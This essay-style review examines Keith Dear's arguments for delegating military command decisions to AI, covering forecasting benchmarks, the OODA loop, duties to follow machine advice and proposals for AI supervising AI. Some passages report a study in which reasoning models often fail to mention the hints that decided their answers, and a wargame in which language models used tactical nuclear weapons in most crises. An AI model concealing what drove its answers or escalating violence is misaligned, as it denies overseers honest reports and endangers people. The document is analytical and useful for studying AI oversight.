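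But Pelrine learned of KataGo's weakness from a second program, which researchers had trained to attack KataGo and which found the weakness after more than a million games. When researchers later trained Go programs to resist the attack, new attacking programs found other ways to beat them. Dear could fairly reply that it took a machine to find a weakness that skilled players had missed. In 2020 he had feared that AI would find the weaknesses of human commanders too. KataGo's defeat suggests that a headquarters would need to test its own software continually by attacking it, and could never be sure it had found every weakness.

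### The second step of the loop

John Boyd, an American fighter pilot and military theorist, described decision-making as a repeating cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, known as the OODA loop. Armed forces often take its lesson to be that whoever completes the cycle faster wins. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, thinks this neglects the most important step, orientation, in which people make sense of what they observe. Boyd thought that genetic heritage, culture, experience and unfolding events shape orientation, which in turn shapes what people look for and what they do.

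Johnson, who lectures in strategic studies at Aberdeen, accepts that AI can help with observation, for example by monitoring several streams of data and picking out unexpected patterns. He expects it to fail at orientation, because a program trained on a fixed set of data is cut off from the politics and culture that give the data meaning. Data is also scarcest for the decisions with the highest stakes. Two nuclear-armed states have never fought a nuclear war, so a program advising on one would have to learn from simulations, in which somebody would have to guess how the enemy reacts. Data cannot answer other questions, such as which interests are worth soldiers' lives and when a state should sue for peace.

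His historical cases are mixed evidence, because people were there to catch the machine's error in both but did so in only one. In 1983 sunlight reflecting off clouds triggered an automated warning of an American missile attack, and the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov dismissed it. Petrov later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. That is good abductive reasoning, but it is also an explicit assumption about the enemy, of the kind Dear wanted every commander to state. Twenty years later a Patriot air-defence system misidentified an American F-18 as hostile, its operators failed to correct the mistake, and the pilot died.

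Dear took a less favourable view of orientation. He described military judgement as heuristics and biases left over from previous conflicts, and much of what Boyd included in orientation fits that description. Johnson concedes that intuition produces biases and blind spots but thinks it gives people "a sporting chance" amid the confusion of war. Neither of them measures how often intuition helps, and Petrov's case can't show this, since he is famous partly because his hunch was right.

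Johnson is more persuasive about how AI could alter a commander's orientation without replacing it. He borrows the computer scientist Stuart Russell's point that a system that selects the data people see has power over them, particularly if it doesn't show what it left out. Dear's proposed software for sorting intelligence reports would have this power. An officer who reads 40 reports out of several hundred also leaves most of them out. The staff could check the software by reading a random sample of the reports it rejected. Dear did not propose such a check, but it would fit his demand for rigour.

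Modern armies practise "mission command", in which senior officers say what they want achieved and leave juniors to work out how. Johnson also fears that a general with a detailed live picture of the battlefield will start directing small units from afar. Junior officers would then lose practice in deciding for themselves, a skill they would badly need if the enemy jammed their communications.

Unlike Hunter and Bowen, Johnson does not treat the limits of AI as permanent. He confines his argument to narrow AI and says a general AI, if anyone could build one, would be able to complete the whole loop without human help. He finds that prospect alarming, but it means his disagreement with Dear is partly about how capable the machines will become.

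### What a forecast is worth

In Brookings' *Artificial intelligence in war* (2020), the economist Avi Goldfarb, who co-wrote *Prediction Machines*, and the political scientist Jon Lindsay apply the book's argument that cheaper prediction makes judgement more valuable to war. They define prediction as inferring missing data, and judgement as specifying payoffs, or how much each possible outcome is worth.

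For example, suppose software estimates a 30 per cent chance that the enemy will shell a town tonight. The commander judges that being caught there would mean a loss of 100, in some unit that combines lives, equipment and time, so staying has an expected loss of 30. If leaving the town means a loss of 10, the force should leave. If the town controls the only river crossing and leaving means a loss of 50, the force should stay. The forecast is the same in both cases, and even with a more accurate one, the commander would still have to judge how much the crossing is worth.

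A program can't avoid this problem, because its builders have to give it some payoffs. Simpson notes that AlphaGo would choose a 90 per cent chance of a narrow win over an 89 per cent chance of a crushing one, because its designers built it to maximise the chance of winning, whatever the margin. The margin hardly matters in Go, but a general may care about it a great deal because it may include soldiers' lives.

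In a longer article in *International Security* in 2022, Goldfarb and Lindsay sorted military tasks by the quality of the data and the clarity of the judgement. They favour automation where the data is good and everyone agrees on what counts as success, as in much administration and logistics. Where the data is good but the values are hard to settle, they want people and machines to work together. They would leave strategy and command to people, because the data is usually poor and the values are difficult. They warn that when a task has clear goals but poor data, armed forces are tempted to automate it too soon.

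Dear could accept almost all of this and still expect commanders to leave the loop. A commander can set the payoffs before the battle and let the machine act on them a thousand times. Judgement then matters more than ever, but the commander exercises it once, in advance. Dear did not make this reply, and it works only while events stay within what the commander set payoffs for, which may not include finding 3,000 refugees at the river crossing. Brookings also questions the assumption that replacing people with AI will speed up war, because friction and controversy are inevitable in national security. A faster forecast will not speed up a decision much if officials are still arguing about what they want.

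### A duty to obey the machine

Simpson comes closer to Dear's position than any of these critics. He uses the term "unpredictable brilliance" for advice that experts would have rejected but that proves decisive, and he takes AlphaGo's 37th move against Lee Sedol as a model of it. He thinks AI's greatest military advantage will probably come from such advice, because it can unbalance an enemy who reasons as people normally do.

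His example is a system that recommends sending a tank into a town where infantry would normally go. Soldiers on foot can easily ambush tanks among buildings, so the recommendation looks reckless. The system may have calculated that this town contains almost no enemy infantry, and that a tank can drive the enemy from positions guarding a bridge before those positions are fully prepared. But the commander may not be able to see that calculation. Following the advice risks wasting scarce forces. It also moves danger from some soldiers to others, who may never know that a machine recommended it.

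Training with the system gives the commander some idea of how far to trust it. Simpson says this doesn't settle the matter, because nobody trains against the real enemy, and the real enemy adapts. Training also produces too few surprising recommendations to test the system well. If one recommendation in fifty is surprising, 500 wargames with one recommendation each will produce about ten surprises. Even if all ten succeed, the true failure rate for such recommendations could still be as high as about a quarter, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

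Simpson concludes that having a person in the loop matters less morally than people assume. He imagines an operator who must hold down a button while a weapon shoots at 1,000 drones in five seconds. The operator is in the loop but can't fairly be blamed for any particular shot. A commander who receives brilliant advice they can't understand can similarly judge only whether the system is reliable in general. That judgement belongs mainly to the institutions that tested and approved the system, so responsibility moves to them. The commander therefore gets neither blame nor credit for following the advice. Simpson foresees a "post-heroic" era in which nobody above the lowest tactical levels will lead as Nelson or Patton did.

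One objection to this comes from medicine, where a patient may reasonably refuse the treatment a machine recommends, even if it works better, because nobody can explain it. Simpson replies that patients accept a risk to themselves, whereas commanders would impose one on others. Soldiers agree to face danger when they join, and in return their superiors must expose them to no more of it than the campaign requires. If an armed force knows that a system's advice achieves the force's aims at lower risk, he says, commanders have a duty to follow it.

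Dear left open whether to risk lives on such advice. Simpson answers yes, provided that the armed force knows the system does better. This condition is hard to meet for the surprising advice that interests him most. The commander must also confirm that the system suits the situation, which reduces the relief that Simpson offers. To decide whether today's war is enough like the one in the tests, the commander must ask what is new about it, and Hunter and Bowen would say that this requires abduction.

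Balis and O'Neill want more experiments in training and exercises before headquarters change how they command. Those experiments could include Dear's comparison of commanders' forecasts with the machine's, though he did not offer it as an answer to Simpson's problem. The comparison would have to continue after commanders had accepted a duty to comply, when they may not put much work into a forecast that can no longer change the order.

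## Dear's later case for delegating decisions, and tests of his claims

Simpson's duty to follow a machine's advice depends on knowing that the machine does better than people. Dear argued for a similar duty in April 2023, in evidence to the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023). To find out whether machines do better, he said, an armed force should measure how often people make mistakes in a given situation, put machines through the same situation and compare the results. If the machines attack the wrong things less often and miss fewer real targets, he said, "it would be unethical not to delegate authority" to them. He imagined a grieving parent suing the Ministry of Defence because it had left a decision to a person when statistics showed that the machine did better.

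In 2019 Dear predicted that commanders would leave the loop, and by 2023 he was saying that they sometimes should, even when the decision was whether to kill. He told the House of Lords that he had long thought so, including while he was a regular officer.

By then he had advised the Prime Minister on science and technology and was running a research centre at Fujitsu, the Japanese technology company. He spent four years at the company, according to Clare Hall's *Keith Dear*, and then founded Cassi, a start-up that uses AI for forecasting and strategy. He now sells the kind of system he recommends, and he acknowledged this to MPs in February 2026. "I would say this, wouldn't I," he said, before recommending that government use AI forecasting everywhere.

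Dear had also broadened his subject. King's College London lists evidence he gave in 2024 to parliamentary inquiries on national strategy and military AI, and several essays he published on Substack that year. One title includes the phrase "War, Wisdom & AGI", and another refers to life under an American AI "umbrella". At the House of Commons Defence Committee's *One-off Session on the Future of Warfare* (2026), Dear defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that outperforms most or perhaps all people in every cognitive domain. He thought fear of its arrival drove much of the urgency in competition between states.

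Dear also now expected AI to supervise AI in war, as it does in finance. He told the House of Lords committee that computers trade in thousandths of a second, and that other computers run the "speed bumps" that protect the market from their errors. But he conceded that a regulator can impose speed bumps on every trader, but nobody can impose them on both sides in a war. Each side will therefore be tempted to remove its own. Kenneth Payne, the King's College London professor who wrote *I, Warbot*, told the same hearing about a RAND wargame between two teams of people and machines. Neither team knew how much the other had delegated to its machines, and the crisis escalated quickly as each tried to strike first.

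### Examining a machine like a soldier

Dear repeated his case in March 2025 at AI UK, an event run by the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI institute. He said that under the law of armed conflict, a force must positively identify a target, and the attack must be necessary, proportionate, humane and lawful. Computer Weekly's *Military AI caught in tension between speed and control* reports his view that examiners could test an AI on all of these requirements, as they test soldiers, sailors and airmen.

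Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, was on the same panel. She argued that armed forces promise meaningful human control over systems designed to reduce human involvement. The less time people have to overrule a machine, the more they trust it, because they can't fully assess the situation themselves. She called such problems "intractable" and thought they would reduce accountability and make it easier to resort to violence.

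Dear accepts much of this description. He told the panel that keeping someone in the loop as war speeds up is "perverse" and "a choice to lose". He suggested that people might set the terms beforehand, and after that "it's an AI watching the AI". Schwarz distrusts the system because people can't supervise it properly, but Dear would remove the human supervisor. Using one AI to check another works only if the two fail in different ways. If both were trained on similar images, both may mistake the same ambulance for a troop carrier.

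Her worry about violence is harder for him to answer, because his test counts errors per decision. If people wrongly approve 5 strikes in 100 and a machine wrongly approves 20 in 1,000, the machine's error rate is less than half as high, but it makes four times as many mistakes. A force that can find targets ten times faster may well attack more of them. The grieving parent Dear describes would still have a case, but the people living under the 1,000 strikes would be worse off.

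Some parts of his examination are easy to set. In a simulator the examiners know which vehicles are hostile, so they can count wrongful attacks and missed targets. They need both counts, because a machine that fired at everything would miss no targets. The 2025 remark quoted by Computer Weekly covers only false negatives, or missed targets, but Dear's version for the Lords covered both kinds of error. If a machine does better on one count and worse on the other, somebody has to decide how many missed enemies count as much as one civilian death.

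Judgments of proportionality are much harder to mark. The law forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and a simulator can't supply the right answer. Examiners could ask experienced commanders and lawyers to judge the same cases and see how often the machine agreed with them. But a machine can't outperform people on a test that treats people's opinions as correct, though it might apply those opinions more consistently than they do.

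Payne told the House of Lords committee that the law of war blurs the idea that everyone has a right to life with the idea that commanders must sometimes weigh numbers of deaths. He saw no straightforward way to program that tension into a machine. He added that a swarm of 10,000 drones has no human equivalent, so examiners would have no human score to compare it with. Courtney Bowman of Palantir, which sells AI to armed forces, worried that scoring outcomes would displace reasoning through each decision. Computer Weekly's *AI can never be given control over combat decisions, Lords told* reports that other witnesses thought AI would probably never be able to judge the context of combat. That forecast is bold, and Dear's examination is a reasonable way to check the parts of it that have answers. The committee advised the government to "proceed with caution".

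Any such examination should also test whether the machine gets the same thing right every time. Image-recognition programs can change their answer when a picture changes only slightly, so a machine that correctly identifies 97 of 100 vehicles from one picture of each might get far fewer right every time if shown ten slightly different pictures of each. Examiners should repeat each case with small changes, such as a different angle or some smoke, and count the vehicles the machine identifies correctly every time.

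Consistency matters more for a machine than for a person, because an army might install one program in a thousand vehicles. Any flaw in the program would then be in every vehicle, whereas a tired gunner's mistake is limited to that gunner.

### Forecasts, markets and ships

Cognitive manoeuvre depends on the ability to predict events, which researchers have tested more thoroughly than anything else in Dear's 2019 article. His company, Cassi, has taken part in the tests. In February 2026 he told the House of Commons Defence Committee that Cassi's model was the world's best and performed "at superforecaster levels", meaning as well as people with exceptional records in forecasting contests.

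Dear was slightly early. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that in early 2026 superforecasters ranked first on ForecastBench, the institute's public test. Cassi tied for second with Grok, a model from Elon Musk's xAI. The superforecasters led by 0.017 on the Brier score, an average of squared errors on which always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25.

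By July Cassi led the AI systems, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that Cassi's accuracy was no longer statistically distinguishable from the superforecasters'. If the two were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 41 per cent of the time. Cassi's program breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and filters out what is stale or irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts, and another analyses their reasoning to produce the final forecast.

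The institute generates some of ForecastBench's questions automatically from data such as share prices and counts of armed clashes, and takes the rest from prediction websites. Cassi was the first model to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on the questions from prediction websites. Many of these questions concern one-off events, so the result counts against Hunter and Bowen's view that programs which generalise from the past can't handle new situations.

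However, the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has relied on a statistical extrapolation since. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those forecasters worked largely alone, although teams do better, and that the questions are unlike the ones decision-makers ask. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has as much at stake as Dear. *Not So Fast* also raises the possibility that models copy market forecasts. ForecastBench shows entrants the current market price for questions from prediction sites, and the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

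*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August. After correcting for the number of tests, it found that no forecaster demonstrably beat the market price it was given. A Cassi entry and the superforecasters' median came closest. Matching a market is useful where one exists, but a headquarters trying to predict whether a brigade will cross a river that night has no market price to start from.

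The forecasting website Metaculus has continued to compare bots with human forecasters. From January to April 2026 it ran a contest for 173 bots and gave 99 of the questions to ten professional forecasters, whose answers it hid from the bots. It then compared the combined forecasts of the ten best bots with those of the professionals. The ten bots' combined forecasts scored -1.25, where zero means the two groups did equally well, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from -4.87 to 2.37. A year earlier the equivalent score was -20.03. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, and Cassi's bot came 14th in the joint table.

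In the summer contest, the bots' score was -0.26, and only four professionals beat every bot (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026). An AI also won the Metaculus Cup, a separate seasonal contest, for the first time (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026). In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville withdrew his opinion of a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

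These results strongly support Dear's optimism about prediction. They are weaker evidence about surprise attacks, since typical questions in the Metaculus contest were about how many cars Tesla would deliver and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares. Neither company was trying to mislead the forecasters about its intentions, as a general planning an attack would.

Commanders also need to forecast what their own actions would cause. Dear told the MPs that "a decision is a prediction", since someone who chooses an action expects a certain result. But a good forecast of whether an enemy will attack doesn't show whether sending ships would prevent it. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts he consulted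 in November thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions.

Even a correct "if" forecast can mislead. In a hypothetical record of 100 crises, half were tense and half calm. A navy sent ships to 40 of the tense crises, and attacks followed in 12 (30 per cent). It stayed away from the other ten, and attacks followed in five (50 per cent). It sent ships to ten of the calm crises, and no attacks followed. It stayed away from the other 40, and attacks followed in two (5 per cent). Overall, attacks followed 24 per cent of deployments but only 14 per cent of the cases without one, so ships appear to provoke attacks. But attacks were less frequent where the ships went, in both tense and calm crises. The overall rate was higher for deployments because the navy made most of them in tense crises, where attacks were more likely.

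Alexander describes a plan at the institute to use the strategy game *Freeciv* by loading a saved position, changing one thing and playing on many times. Historians can't do the same with a real crisis, such as rerunning it without the ships. Cognitive manoeuvre needs this kind of evidence, and so far nobody seems to have produced it for military decisions.

### Better plans, or faster ones

Dear told the MPs that everybody who had bet against AI progress had been wrong, and that judgement would probably be the next advantage humans lost. He said the length of task AI could complete alone was doubling every four months. In 2025 it could do tasks that take a person an hour, and on this trend it would do tasks that take a full working year by 2029. His arithmetic is right, because eleven doublings take 44 months and turn one hour into about 2,000. At the older rate he also mentioned, a doubling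 every seven months, AI would reach that point in about 2031. But the usual measure, from the research group METR, is the length of task that a system completes half the time, and a commander would want a much higher success rate.

The US Air Force has come closest to a direct test of planning. In its DASH 3 experiment in 2025, officers and software proposed courses of action for tactical problems. The Air Force reported that 97 per cent of the best software's proposals were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of the officers' proposals. The officers took about 19 minutes to produce theirs. The result supports Dear's case on narrow, urgent problems. However, it compares the best program with the officers as a group, and a valid plan can still fail when carried out.

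Payne's own experiment, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), tested much larger decisions. Three language models played 21 simulated nuclear crises against one another, and a model used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of them. No people played the same crises, so the result can't show whether the models chose worse than human leaders would have.

Dear reasonably asked the MPs to say what would change their minds, so that engineers could try to meet the challenge. For command, one answer would be a long series of wargames against human opponents who learn from each defeat, with some staffs following the machine's plans and others making their own. Umpires would count casualties and ground lost as well as victories. No published trial appears to have done this.

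### Reasons on paper

AlphaGo produced no explanation for its 37th move, whereas language models can write pages of reasoning before they answer. That reasoning could ease Dear's worry about correct advice that nobody can explain, but an officer needs to know whether it describes how the model reached its answer.

Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of those cases on average, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. In the remaining cases, someone reading the model's explanation would not have learned what had decided its answer.

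Both models are old now, and written reasons can also be accurate. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system forecast American interest rates about as well as the market and wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers", which fits the result. But officers in a headquarters will naturally prefer plans with reasons they like, and if engineers retrain the software on those preferences, it may learn to write agreeable reasons for the same plans. Changing the inputs is still a better check on the advice than reading the reasons given for it.

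None of this tests the other half of Dear's claim, that the unexplained military advice would be correct. To test that, a headquarters would have to record the recommendations its officers couldn't understand and score them separately from the rest.

### Who states the assumptions

Dear expected the quickest benefit to come from commanders having to state their mental models, but this is still the least tested of his claims. To test it, researchers would need to compare orders and plans from before and after a headquarters adopted AI, counting the predictions that gave a probability, a deadline and a reason, and nobody seems to have done so.

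Dear's evidence to the House of Commons Defence Committee suggests that Britain had made little progress. He said government still treated planning as something done by people "sat around a table having an argument". The accountability table in the defence industrial strategy listed posts instead of named people, and he guessed that half the officials would have changed jobs within two years. This is one critic's testimony, and because the ministry had by his account hardly deployed AI, it isn't evidence of what happens in a headquarters that has.

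The forecasting bots that Metaculus itself runs already follow the sort of rule that Dear wanted for commanders. Before giving a probability, each bot must write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, how the answer could turn out to be no, and how it could turn out to be yes. A brigade commander could answer the same four questions in a few minutes.

Dear tried to meet this standard in front of the MPs. He gave a checkable forecast, a 30 per cent chance that Britain would have carried out its strategic defence review by 2030 in a way that a reasonable observer would accept. When an MP later asked him for the probability of a major conventional war, he said about 20 per cent, up from about 10 per cent a few years earlier. He didn't say by when, so nobody will be able to score that forecast.
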